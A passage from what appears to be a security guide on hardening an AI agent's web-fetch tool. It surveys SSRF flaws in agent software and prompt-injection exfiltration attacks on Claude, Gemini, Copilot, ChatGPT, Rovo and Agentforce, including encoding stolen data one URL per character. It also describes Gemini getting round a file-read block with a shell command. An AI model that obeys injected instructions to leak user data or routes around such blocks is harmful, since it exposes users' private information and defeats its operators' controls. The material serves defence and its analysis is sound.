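The magazine's site redirects to a host that begins with `www`. The tool does not follow the redirect because that is a different host from the one on the allow-list, but the developer can add it.

### Matching the exact host

An error in step 4 affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its WebFetch tool could read certain trusted sites, such as the documentation of the Python language, without asking the user. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), which reproduces the security advisory, explains that the code tested only whether the host began with a trusted name. But a host name can continue after the trusted part:

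```
starts_with("magazine.example.attacker.test", "magazine.example")   true
"magazine.example.attacker.test" = "magazine.example"               false
```

An attacker who registered such a name could have made Claude Code contact it and send it private data without the user's consent. Kong and colleagues deceived language models with the same kind of misleading subdomain that worked on a program here. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the first safe one. Checking for internal addresses would not have helped, because the attacker's site would have been public.

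Testing the end of the name instead of the beginning also fails, because `mymagazine.example` ends with `magazine.example`. A developer who wants to permit subdomains has to include the dot and test for `.magazine.example`. Nette's *SSRF Protection* describes a wildcard that does this in a PHP framework's URL checker. The wildcard also permits subdomains that the site's owner lends to users or has forgotten about.

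OWASP advises against regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. An unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so a pattern that leaves the dots in `www.venue.example` unescaped also accepts `www-venue.example`, which someone else can register. A coding guide by dipsylala still recommends a regular expression, but one that escapes the dots and covers the whole URL, which avoids this error. For a short list of hosts, an equality test works just as well and is harder to get wrong.

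### One URL, two parsers

The code that checks a URL has to find the host in it, and the library that sends the request usually parses the URL again. If the two parsers place the end of the host name differently, the check approves one host and the request goes to another.

This happened twice in vLLM, a program that runs language models and can download images from URLs that users supply. vLLM could restrict these downloads to listed hosts. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* shows that the check used one Python parser and the library that sent the request used another. The parsers followed different URL specifications and interpreted backslashes differently, so an attacker could write a URL that passed the check but led to an unlisted host. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* lists versions before 0.14.1 as affected.

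To fix this, the developers switched the check to the parser that the request library used. But vLLM had a second download function, for several downloads at once, which sent its requests through a different library with a third parser. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411*, this parser and the new check also disagreed about backslashes, so an attacker could still get past the restriction.

A developer can avoid the problem by parsing the URL once, building a new URL from the checked parts and passing only the new URL to the request library. The new URL contains no backslash or user name, which parsers often interpret differently. OWASP (2024) also warns about Unicode characters that software converts into others. A library might convert an unusual full stop into an ordinary one after the check and so change the host, so the procedure normalises the host before comparing it.

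### Public names for internal addresses

Some developers block known internal addresses instead of listing permitted ones. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) gives an example in which the code searches the host for forbidden strings. Such a list has to cover many spellings, because all of the roughly 16.8 million addresses that start with 127 refer to the machine itself, and software may accept each of them in decimal, octal or hexadecimal notation. Even a complete list would fail, because anyone can register a public name and point it to 127.0.0.1 in DNS.

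Step 6 also forbids certain addresses, but it examines the numbers that DNS returned, not text written by the model. At that point each address has a single form, and the code can test whether it falls within a range:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0 to 127.255.255.255 | Loopback: the machine itself |
| 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255 | Private networks |
| 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255 | Private networks |
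| 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 | Private networks |
| 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255 | Link-local: devices on the same network segment, and cloud metadata services |

IPv6 has equivalent ranges, and other ranges are reserved too, so it is safer to accept only addresses that a standard library classifies as public. Metadata services deserve particular attention because a machine rented from a cloud provider can query them for information about itself, which may include temporary login credentials.

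Checking the addresses is not enough if the request library then looks up the name again. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker controls the DNS answers for a name and returns a public address during the check, then 127.0.0.1 when the library connects. dipsylala classifies this as a "time of check, time of use" fault, meaning that something changes between the check and the action that depends on it. Connecting to the address that passed the check, as in step 7, prevents this. The code still has to send the original host name, because one address may serve many sites and the certificate is for the name.

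Requiring https also makes rebinding less useful. An internal service that uses only plain HTTP cannot set up the encrypted connection, and one that uses https would need a valid certificate for the attacker's domain. The attacker may still learn from the error or the delay whether a program is listening on the port.

With a short list of exact hosts, an attacker would have to take over the DNS records of the magazine or the venue before trying rebinding. Steps 5 to 7 matter more for a research agent that may visit any public site, because step 4 then has no list to apply.

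### Redirects, methods and size

Many sites have pages that forward visitors to whatever address the link contains, for instance to count clicks. If the magazine has such a page, an attacker can write a link that starts at the magazine and ends at the metadata service. A request library that follows redirects automatically will follow that link to the end without another check. In the vLLM code that OSV reproduces, the host check covers only the first address, and a setting controls whether the library follows redirects.

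OWASP recommends switching redirects off, which is the simplest solution if the permitted sites don't need them. Otherwise the code has to treat every redirect as a new URL, as in step 9.

Restricting the tool to GET requests stops the model from submitting most forms, but it would not have protected TicketOracle, where a GET request deletes a user. The restriction does help protect some metadata services. The newer version of Amazon's service requires a session token that the client must first obtain with a PUT request, according to Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6604*. Google's and Microsoft's services require a special header, according to UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth*. Both protections fail if the developer lets the model choose the method and headers.

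The limits on time and size keep a hostile site from tying up the server or filling its memory. They also keep very long pages out of the model's context.

OWASP also advises against passing raw responses back to the user. An agent can only partly follow this advice, because the model has to read the page to answer a question about it and may then repeat what it read. The tool can at least remove headers and error details.

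### Tools that did not check the destination

The faults above are small errors in existing checks, but several agent programs did not check the destination at all.

AgentScope, a framework for building multi-agent applications, includes tools that accept URLs and produce variations of an image or transcribe a recording. NVD's *CVE-2026-6604 Detail* (2026) lists the functions behind these tools as vulnerable to SSRF in versions up to 1.0.18. It adds that an exploit is public and that the vendor did not respond to the report. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-6604* (2026) still listed no solution.

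Hermes Codex reproduces the faulty function, which fetches any address that starts with "http://" or "https://", including internal ones. The function tries to open any other text as a file on the server, so in theory an attacker could also read local files. A stricter scheme rule would have blocked this file access.

An attacker who uses these tools can work out which internal services exist from the error messages, which differ depending on whether the connection failed, timed out or returned the wrong format. The attacker doesn't see the internal page itself, because AgentScope passes the response to an OpenAI service that expects an image or audio and rejects the page.

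A similar fault appeared in August 2026 in a tool that returns a web page's structure and runs on a server that offers tools to models. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, the code checked only that the address was a well-formed web URL. This tool returned the fetched page to the caller, so an attacker could read internal pages directly.

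### Confirmation without a check in Aider

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in Aider, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. The paper's auditing program maps the routes from an agent's inputs to its risky operations, then writes test conversations to find which routes an attacker could use. It found 44 vulnerabilities that it could trigger across five coding agents.

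In the Aider test, a project's README file gave the address of a cloud metadata service as the location of some documentation. The auditing program asked Aider to read the file, then to write a function to fetch the documentation and test the connection. Aider extracts URLs from such requests and asks the user to confirm each one. Its scraper then requested the metadata address, because neither the URL extraction code nor the scraper checked whether the destination was internal.

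The confirmation step could have stopped the request only if the user recognised the numeric address of a metadata service, an address that a program can detect every time.

The test message itself asked Aider for the metadata address, so the result shows that the scraper has no check, but not that a hostile README would be enough to start the request. The evidence is the requests Aider made, and Lv and colleagues don't claim to have obtained credentials. Normally, no metadata service would answer a request from a developer's laptop.

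The public records of the flaw are also inconsistent. VulDB's *Submit #819911*, the original report, claims that Aider makes the request without warning the user, but Lv and colleagues describe the confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2026-10177 Detail* places the flaw in `api_docs.py`. According to Lv and colleagues, Aider created that file during the test, so it is not part of Aider's source code. The repair belongs in the scraper. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026) noted that a proposed fix had not yet been accepted.

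Like Aider's own scraper, the file that Aider wrote fetched any URL it received. Other coding agents also tend to leave out the URL check. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six models programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities and tested whether the resulting code both worked and resisted the original attack. The instructions did not mention security. The code did both in three of 126 SSRF cases (2.4%), compared with 34.3% of cases involving memory-handling errors.

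Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking for secure code and repeated the tests with four of the models. Overall success rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of them, but success on SSRF remained among the lowest. They suggest that a model can add a bounds check just by coding carefully, but that the code alone does not show which destinations it should refuse. The SSRF figure rests on only seven scenarios. Nobody told the models which hosts to permit, so a developer who supplies the list and the procedure may get better results. A developer could also use an existing checker such as Nette's, which by default accepts only public addresses over https on port 443.

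### A configured restriction that one mode ignored

Even a correct allow-list has no effect if the program ignores it. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, lets its operator list the tools and commands the agent may use. For example, an entry can permit only the shell command `echo`, which prints text. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, earlier versions ignored such limits on commands in "yolo" mode, where the agent acts without asking for approval, so an entry meant to permit only `echo` permitted every command.

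This list covers commands, not URLs, but an agent that can run any shell command can also fetch any address without using the tool that checks URLs. Google recommended a strict list for automated jobs that read bug reports from strangers. These jobs have no person to approve each step, so they depended on the restriction that the program ignored.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Elad Meged of the security company Novee demonstrated the attack on Google's own code repository, using the settings Google's documentation recommends. Meged found related weaknesses in agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. He attributes them to programs in which later stages rely on an early decision that something is safe, and he recommends checking again at the point of use. For a URL, that means checking immediately before connecting.

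Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0, but that score also covers a second flaw, in how the agent loaded configuration files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes only this second flaw, so a security team that read only that entry would not learn that the command list had failed. Version 0.39.1 fixes both flaws. Google warns that the update may break some automated jobs that relied on commands missing from their lists.

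A developer could have found the fault by configuring the list, switching on each mode in turn and asking the agent to run a forbidden command. The same test works for URL lists. Sending the forbidden tool call directly to the software gives a clearer result, because if the model declines to make the call, the tester can't tell whether the software would have blocked it.

### Denying traffic by default

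The network can provide a second check that doesn't depend on the tool's code. OWASP recommends running code that fetches remote pages in a separate network and setting firewalls to block all internal traffic except what an application needs. An agent's developer can apply the same firewall rule to outbound internet traffic, an approach known as default-deny egress.

Ordinary firewall rules use IP addresses, which work well for internal services but poorly for public websites, because a site's address can change and one address may serve thousands of unrelated sites. A developer can instead route all outbound requests through a proxy, a server that forwards requests for other machines. The firewall lets the machine that runs `read_page` contact only the proxy, and the proxy forwards requests only to hosts on its own list.

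UnveilTech, which sells security scanning, describes Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payment company Stripe. The application asks Smokescreen to connect to a named host. Smokescreen looks up the name, checks the resulting IP address and then connects, so an attacker cannot change the DNS answer between the check and the connection. The proxy therefore performs steps 5 to 7 instead of the tool's code. Each application can have its own allow-list, which is useful because a payment page and a chat assistant have no reason to reach the same sites.

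A proxy would not have protected the user records in TicketOracle's original setup, because a request to 127.0.0.1 never leaves the machine and so doesn't pass through a firewall or proxy elsewhere on the network. The developer has to move the fetching tool to another machine or an isolated container, where 127.0.0.1 refers to that machine or container. The administrative service is then at a different address, which the firewall can block.

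Firewall rules and proxy lists also need maintenance. OWASP advises giving each rule an owner and an expiry process, and logging both accepted and blocked connections. On the ticket site, a blocked request means either that the developer forgot to list a legitimate site or that somebody got the model to write a forbidden address.

### Authentication on internal services

OWASP notes that many servers run local services without authentication, and TicketOracle does too. If TicketOracle's administrative service required a password or access token, a request from the fetching tool would fail even if it came from the right machine and had passed every other check.

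This works only if the token stays out of the model's context and the fetching tool doesn't attach it to every request. FastMCP, for example, attached the developer's credentials to every request.

### Which code faults the network catches

The table applies to a setup in which the fetching tool runs on a separate machine and can reach the network only through the proxy, which compares hosts exactly.

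| Fault in the code | Proxy and firewall | Authentication on internal services |
|---|---|---|
| No check of the destination, as in AgentScope and Aider | Block internal and unlisted hosts | Protects internal data |
| Matching only the start of the host, as in Claude Code | Block the attacker's site | No effect, since the site is outside |
| Two parsers, as in vLLM | Block the host that the request library actually asks for | Protects internal data |
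| A different DNS answer the second time | The proxy looks up and checks the address itself | Protects internal data |
| Unchecked redirect to an unlisted host | Block the new connection | Protects internal data |
| Opening a local file | No effect, since there is no network traffic | No effect |
| Ignored command list, as in Gemini CLI | Block the command's connections to unlisted hosts, but the command still runs | Protects services whose credentials the command cannot read |
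| Private data in a URL on a permitted host | No effect | No effect |

The last row follows from how the proxy handles https. The proxy receives the host name so it can open the connection, but encryption hides the path and the query from it. An operator can have the proxy decrypt the traffic, but the proxy then has access to everything the agent sends and receives.

The two lists should also be independent. If the proxy uses the same matching code as the tool, an attacker who gets past one can get past both the same way. Many coding agents run on developers' own computers, often without a proxy, so the check in the agent's code may be the only one.

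## How data leaks through addresses the allow-list permits

Suppose `magazine.example`, one of the two outside sites the ticket assistant may read, gives its readers free blogs with traffic statistics. An attacker opens a blog there and posts a hostile review on the ticket site. The review gets the assistant to request a page of the blog, with a visitor's email address after the question mark in the URL. The URL uses https, its host is on the list, the IP address is public and the certificate is valid, so the tool's code and the proxy both let the request through. The attacker then reads the email address in the blog's statistics.

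An allow-list of hosts controls which server receives a request, but an attacker doesn't need to own that server to collect the data, only to be able to read an account, a log or a page there. Security researchers have demonstrated leaks through permitted hosts in products from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and Microsoft, and every allow-list check worked correctly.

### Shared services on the list

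Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, by default allows outbound traffic only to a list of domains. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor extracted files despite this restriction. Simon Willison (2026) explains in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that the list included Anthropic's own API, through which programs use its models. PromptArmor's injected text supplied the API key of an attacker's account and told the agent to upload every file it could see. The files went to that account, where the attacker could download them.

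All of Anthropic's customers use the same host, and the API key in the request determines whose account receives the data. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described this route in October 2025 in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. In his attack, injected text makes Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it. Rehberger had first considered sending the data through the API's chat function, so blocking only the path for file uploads might not be enough. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could instead reject requests that use any API key other than the user's.

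Attackers could still extract data through the API in March 2026, when the security company Oasis disclosed an attack it called Claudy Day. According to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, the attack combined an invisible prompt injection, a data leak through the API and a redirect flaw. *The Claudy Day Vulnerability Chains Prompt Injection, Open Redirects, and Data Exfiltration* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic had patched the injection flaw by 18 March and was still working on the other two.

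Antigravity, Google's programming environment for coding agents, limits its browser tool to a list of domains. In November 2025, PromptArmor found that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a web page posing as an integration guide hid instructions for the agent in tiny type. Following those instructions, Google's Gemini model collected code and Amazon login credentials from the user's project and used the browser tool to send them to webhook.site inside a URL.

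The attack also bypassed Antigravity's default block on opening files that a project keeps out of version control, which included the file with the credentials. Gemini's file-reading tools enforced the block, so Gemini read the file with a shell command. Google had already listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix, so reports of it were ineligible for a reward. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft does less damage.

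Some shared services are harder to recognise. The email program Superhuman had a content security policy (CSP) that permitted images from `docs.google.com`. A CSP is an allow-list that a web page gives the browser to limit where it loads images and other resources from. Google Forms runs on the same host and saves data that arrives in an ordinary GET request, such as a request for an image. In January 2026 researchers used a hostile email to make Superhuman's assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to a form they controlled. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix.

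A narrower entry can help when the shared service has its own path. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that developers can give to Claude, describes entries such as `example.com/blog`, which permit only part of a site. The ticket site's developer could use such an entry to permit the magazine's articles and exclude the readers' blogs. But the tool also permits all subdomains of a listed domain, so an entry for `magazine.example` would permit every blog if the magazine gave each one its own subdomain.

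### A domain that expired

A permitted host can also change owners. In September 2025 Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. Companies use a public Salesforce form to collect enquiries from potential customers, and the researchers put their injected text in one. When an employee later asked the assistant about that enquiry, the assistant looked up other customers' email addresses and added them to the URL of an image in its answer.

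Salesforce's Content Security Policy (CSP) was supposed to stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites, but it permitted every subdomain of `my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and found the customer data in their server logs.

Most of the checks in `read_page` would not have caught this, because the host matched the list and the new owner of a domain can obtain a valid certificate for it. Salesforce corrected the CSP and then introduced "Trusted URLs", which stops the assistant from generating links to domains the company doesn't trust. Trusted URLs also depends on a list of domains, so someone still has to remove entries when a registration lapses. OWASP advises giving every firewall rule an owner and an expiry process, and the same advice applies to these lists.

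### Permitted servers that fetch other addresses

Some permitted servers will fetch another address for anyone who asks, for example to resize an image or generate a thumbnail. The browser contacts only the permitted server, which then contacts the attacker's server. Checking redirects doesn't help, because the browser never receives one.

trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes this as one of two ways in which an image's URL can carry data out of a chat. Either the browser fetches the image itself, or a permitted server does so for it. The post traces two attacks on Microsoft's Copilot to this channel. EchoLeak, from 2025, used a form of Markdown (a simple notation for formatting text) that writes an image's address separately from the image itself. SearchLeak, from 2026, used HTML.

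Researchers at the security company Varonis built SearchLeak from three flaws, which SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* summarises:

1. The victim clicks a link to Copilot's search page. Text in the link becomes an instruction to Copilot, which searches the victim's data for items such as emails or document titles.
2. Copilot's answer contains an image tag with the results in its URL. Because of a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two processes, the browser acts on the tag while the answer is still arriving.
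3. The image's URL leads to Bing, which the CSP permits. Bing's server then requests the attacker's address, with the data in it.

The last step is server-side request forgery (SSRF) with Bing as the server, but here the request sends data out, even though the allow-list works as written. The Next Web notes that a filter based on site reputation would also have allowed the original link, because it led to microsoft.com.

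Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and says it has no evidence of malicious use. Varonis advises companies to watch for unusual requests to Bing's image service and to reduce how much content Copilot indexes. A developer who writes a CSP can also check whether each host fetches addresses on request, and permit only hosts that don't.

### Requests that bypass the list

An enforced restriction on one tool, like a rule in the prompt, doesn't cover other tools or the program that displays the agent's answer. Rovo, Atlassian's agent for project tickets and company documents, has one tool for searching the web and another for opening the results. An administrator can switch off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows that the tool for opening results stays active.

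In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's address and opened it without asking for approval. When the user returned to the chat, it showed the suggested changes and no sign of the leak. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number, but more than two months later it had not replied to follow-up messages, and Rovo was still vulnerable. Rovo also displays images from addresses the model writes, so data could still leak through those addresses if the second tool were removed.

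Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison noted in May 2026 that these messages could leak data even though they went only to the user, because they could contain images from outside sites, and opening a message sent requests for those images. The leaked data could include OneDrive links that let anyone download a file without logging in.

When a message contains a link, apps such as Slack and Telegram request the page to show a preview with its title and a thumbnail, so data can leak without the user opening the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how injected text can make an agent reply with a link that contains private data, which the app then sends to the attacker's server when it requests the page. Because the app makes this request, only the agent's message to Telegram passes through a proxy around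 the agent.

OpenClaw, a popular agent often used through messaging apps, was vulnerable with its default Telegram settings, but users can turn off link previews in its configuration file. Slack lets the sending program turn them off for each message (Willison, 2024, *21st August 2024*). PromptArmor runs a test site where users can check whether their combination of agent and app sends preview requests. A developer could also remove links that fail the tool-call check from the agent's reply.

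### From permitted hosts to permitted URLs

Redirects are one reason OpenAI gives for not relying on a list of trusted sites in ChatGPT. The other is that people visit far more sites than any list covers, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through. OpenAI therefore moved from approving sites to approving exact URLs.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts the early history. Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft added a CSP to Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` in December, but did not explain how the check decided which URLs were safe. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps did not have the check. Rehberger found ways to bypass the check and reported some of them in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat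 History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A single email with hidden text made the agent add data from the user's inbox to an attacker's URL and open that URL. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's security software could not see it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as it received them.

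Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo of Radware got around the new rule. His attack uses an email that contains a ready-made URL for every letter and digit, and one for a space. The injected instructions tell ChatGPT to find the private data and open the matching URL for each character in turn. The attacker then reads the data from the order of the requests. This doesn't break the rule, because ChatGPT never alters an address.

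Requests may arrive in the wrong order, so Babo also made a separate set of URLs for each position in the text. Each position needs 26 URLs for letters and 10 for digits, so a block of ten characters needs 360, plus those for spaces. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and a few days later sent an improved version of the attack, which it said worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

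*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) had already described an attack on ChatGPT that spelled data out by opening one URL per character. The paper suggested that ChatGPT could refuse to open links whenever a prompt contained pasted text, but predicted that attackers would keep finding new ways to extract data as long as ChatGPT opened arbitrary URLs.

### OpenAI's index of public URLs

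The ban on altering URLs failed because the attacker could supply the URLs. After the ZombieAgent attack, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the links met further conditions. One condition, according to the January 2026 press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, is that the link appears in a well-known public index.

OpenAI explained the general rule later that month. A crawler, a program that finds web pages by following links, records public URLs in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When the agent is about to load a URL automatically, software checks whether that exact URL is in the index. If it is, the agent loads it. If not, the software either has the agent try another site or shows the user the URL with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation.

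A URL that already existed on the public web is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. A URL ending in a ticket buyer's email address would almost certainly be missing from the index, even if its host was well known. Checking URLs against the index would therefore stop the leak to the blog on `magazine.example`, which a list of hosts lets through.

OpenAI claims only that the index guards against quiet leaks through the URL itself. The index doesn't establish that a page is honest or free of injected instructions. It also doesn't fully prevent an attacker from spelling out data using one page per character. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper on the method, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this weakness. The attacker's URLs now have to be in the index, but anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has 36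 indexed pages. Injected text can assign a letter or digit to each page, however innocent its address looks.

Rehberger believes ChatGPT also treats a URL in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat, so someone who pastes in a hostile document might approve its links without noticing them. He warns that a good check protects only the features that use it, as the macOS and iOS apps had shown.

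### Claude's rule and the loophole in it

Anthropic's rule depended on where in the conversation a URL had appeared. When Anthropic released `web_fetch` for developers in September 2025, the tool could not fetch URLs that Claude had composed. Anthropic's documentation from before July 2026 lists the permitted sources as user messages, results from tools that run on the developer's side, and earlier results from web search or `web_fetch`.

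Software enforces this rule, and when Willison tested the version in the Claude app, it refused addresses Claude had constructed. But he pointed out that developers often copy untrusted text into the "user message", and that their own tools may return untrusted results too. If the ticket site's developer gave the assistant `web_fetch`, every link in a hostile review returned by `get_reviews` would become a permitted URL.

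On 9 July 2026, Ayush Paul published an attack that used another of the permitted sources, links on pages that `web_fetch` had already fetched. Claude visited the website of an invented coffee shop, which claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by following links letter by letter (Willison, 2026, *15th July 2026*). Each page that Claude opened supplied links for the next letter, so `web_fetch` accepted them. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to notice.

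Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that `web_fetch` could send only GET requests, so a rule allowing an agent to read but not write would not have prevented the leak.

The check worked as documented. Anthropic's documentation had always listed fetched pages as a source of permitted URLs, so a site that generates pages on demand can supply an unlimited number of them. OpenAI's index makes this harder because the crawler must have found each URL before the conversation.

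Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no reward. It closed the loophole by no longer letting `web_fetch` follow links from the pages it fetches. As a result, Claude can't open a source linked in an article unless the link also appears in a permitted place, such as a search result. Willison describes the fix only for links in fetched pages, so developers still need to consider what enters the user's message and their own tools' results.

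### How much a choice of URL can reveal

An exact-URL rule stops the model from writing data into an address, but the model still chooses which address to request. If an attacker can see which of *N* permitted URLs the model picked, one request can distinguish *N* messages, and *k* requests can distinguish *N*ᵏ. In bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, the most that *k* requests can convey through these choices is

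```
log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N
```

With 36 allowed URLs, each request can convey log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, which is enough for one letter or digit. The table shows the fewest requests that could convey each of three kinds of secret. The key consists of 40 random characters from a set of 64.

| Permitted URLs the attacker can observe | Bits per request | Six-digit code (19.9 bits) | Ten-digit phone number (33.2 bits) | Key (240 bits) |
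|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 34 | 240 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 7 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 4,096 | 12.0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Embrace The Red suggests that an attacker could use thousands of URLs and teach the model what each one stands for, but does not report a test. Doubling the number of URLs adds only one bit per request. It also makes the model's task harder, because the model has to find the right URL in a longer list each time.

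Even a single URL can reveal one bit, because the attacker learns something from whether a request arrives. Injected text might tell an agent to open a certain page only if the user's inbox mentions a planned merger. An attacker who saw the request could then trade shares on that information.

The rule does prevent large-scale theft. Anthropic's tool accepts URLs of up to 250 characters. If the model could write them freely and the host and path took up 50 characters, one request could carry 200 letters and digits. With 36 fixed URLs, one for each letter and digit, the same text takes 200 requests. A one-megabyte file would take about 1.5 million requests, whereas the attack on Claude Cowork could upload whole files.

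All these figures depend on the attacker seeing which address the agent requests. The two tools on the ticket site, `get_event` and `get_reviews`, can together request 1,000 addresses, which would allow about 10 bits per request. But the requests go to the ticket site's own server, and an outsider can't read its logs. The choice of address would leak only if the site published something that changed with each request, such as page-view counts. For the same reason, a list of exact URLs on sites with no public statistics is much safer than one that includes pages on an attacker's site.

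### Caching, repeat visits and request caps

To limit how much data an agent can leak by fetching one URL per letter, Rehberger proposes either caching each response for a few minutes or forbidding the agent from visiting the same URL twice in one session. In either case, the attacker's server receives only the first request for each URL, so the word "metallica" would arrive as "metalic", without the second "l" and the second "a".

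An attacker can usually fill such gaps by guessing, and a better encoding avoids them. If the model visits ten of 36 URLs without repeating any, there are 36 × 35 × … × 27 possible sequences, which corresponds to 49.7 bits. With repeats allowed, the figure is 51.7 bits, so in theory the limit on repeats barely reduces how much data the attacker can extract. If the order of the requests is lost, the attacker learns only which ten URLs the model visited, and the 254 million possible selections correspond to 27.9 bits.

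ZombieAgent uses separate URLs for each character position, so no URL repeats and each one shows where its character belongs. In Paul's attack, each page supplied new links, so a ban on repeat visits would probably not have stopped it. Such limits are most useful when the attacker has few permitted URLs.

Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages to save time, which can also leave ordinary users with outdated information. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes how Claude kept giving an old limit of 101 rows from Slack's documentation after the page had changed to 201, and gives the cache as the likely cause.

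A cache could close the channel completely if the agent read only copies that the crawler had stored before the conversation. The attacker's server would then receive no request, so the attacker would learn nothing from the model's choice. OpenAI describes a weaker safeguard, in which its software uses the index to decide whether the agent may load the live page. Stored copies would be useless for information that changes by the hour, such as news or ticket prices.

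A cap on requests directly limits how much data can leak. In 2024 ChatGPT opened at most ten URLs per prompt, so the attack in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* could send only ten characters at a time. With 4,096 URLs to choose from, the same ten requests could convey up to 120 bits, enough for 23 letters and digits. Developers can set a cap with Anthropic's `max_uses` parameter, but there is no default limit. A cap of five requests with 36 URLs allows 25.8 bits, enough for a six-digit code but not a ten-digit phone number.

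A cap per prompt doesn't limit the total that leaks over several prompts. Radware demonstrated this with ChatGPT's memory feature. A shared file planted two rules in the memory. The first was to read an email from the attacker and carry out its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to store any sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after opening a connected service such as Gmail, but not from opening a connected service after using memory. At ten characters per message, an attacker could collect 200 characters over 20 messages. The cap has to cover a longer period, or count requests to the same site across conversations.

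Anyone watching the traffic can easily notice an agent spelling out a secret, since few ordinary tasks involve opening dozens of tiny pages on one site. But each request looks harmless on its own. Lan and colleagues warn that splitting a secret across several requests can defeat filters that inspect requests one at a time. A filter for this kind of leak has to examine all the requests in a conversation together.

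## Information-flow tracking, human approval and restricted modes

An allow-list checks only where a request goes, not whether the visitor or a stranger's review led the model to make it, or whether a string in the URL is a page number or part of somebody's email address. Software can determine both by recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record as the agent works. Lan and colleagues identify this tracking, together with isolating an agent's capabilities, as the step beyond hardening the prompt.

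### Following a review into a tool call

Information-flow tracking attaches labels to data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for integrity (whether the data comes from a trusted source) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Anything the agent derives from several inputs inherits the strictest combination of their labels:

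```
integrity(result) = untrusted, if any input is untrusted
readers(result)   = people who may read every one of the inputs
```

In the earlier attack on the ticket site, a hostile review gets the assistant to open a page of the attacker's blog on `magazine.example` with the visitor's email address in the URL.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's question | Trusted | The visitor and the ticket site |
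| Visitor's email address | Trusted | The visitor and the ticket site |
| Reviews | Untrusted | Anyone |
| URL the model writes after reading all of these | Untrusted | The visitor and the ticket site |

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies, which the developer could combine into a rule for `read_page`. Under this rule, the tool may send a request if only trusted data influenced it, or if everyone who can see the request may read the data in it. The URL fails both conditions, because a review influenced it and the magazine's bloggers may not read the visitor's email address. The software therefore blocks the call, even though the host is on the allow-list. The review's wording doesn't matter, because the software labels everything that `get_reviews` returns as untrusted.

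The software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model, so it treats all of them as influences. As a result, the assistant could do very little after reading one review. If the visitor next asks for tour news, the harmless URL of the magazine's tour page inherits the same labels, and the software blocks it too.

This method also assumes the user is trusted. In TicketOracle's typed attacks, the user was the attacker, so the labels would have let those requests through. A public chat still needs the destination and authorisation checks described earlier.

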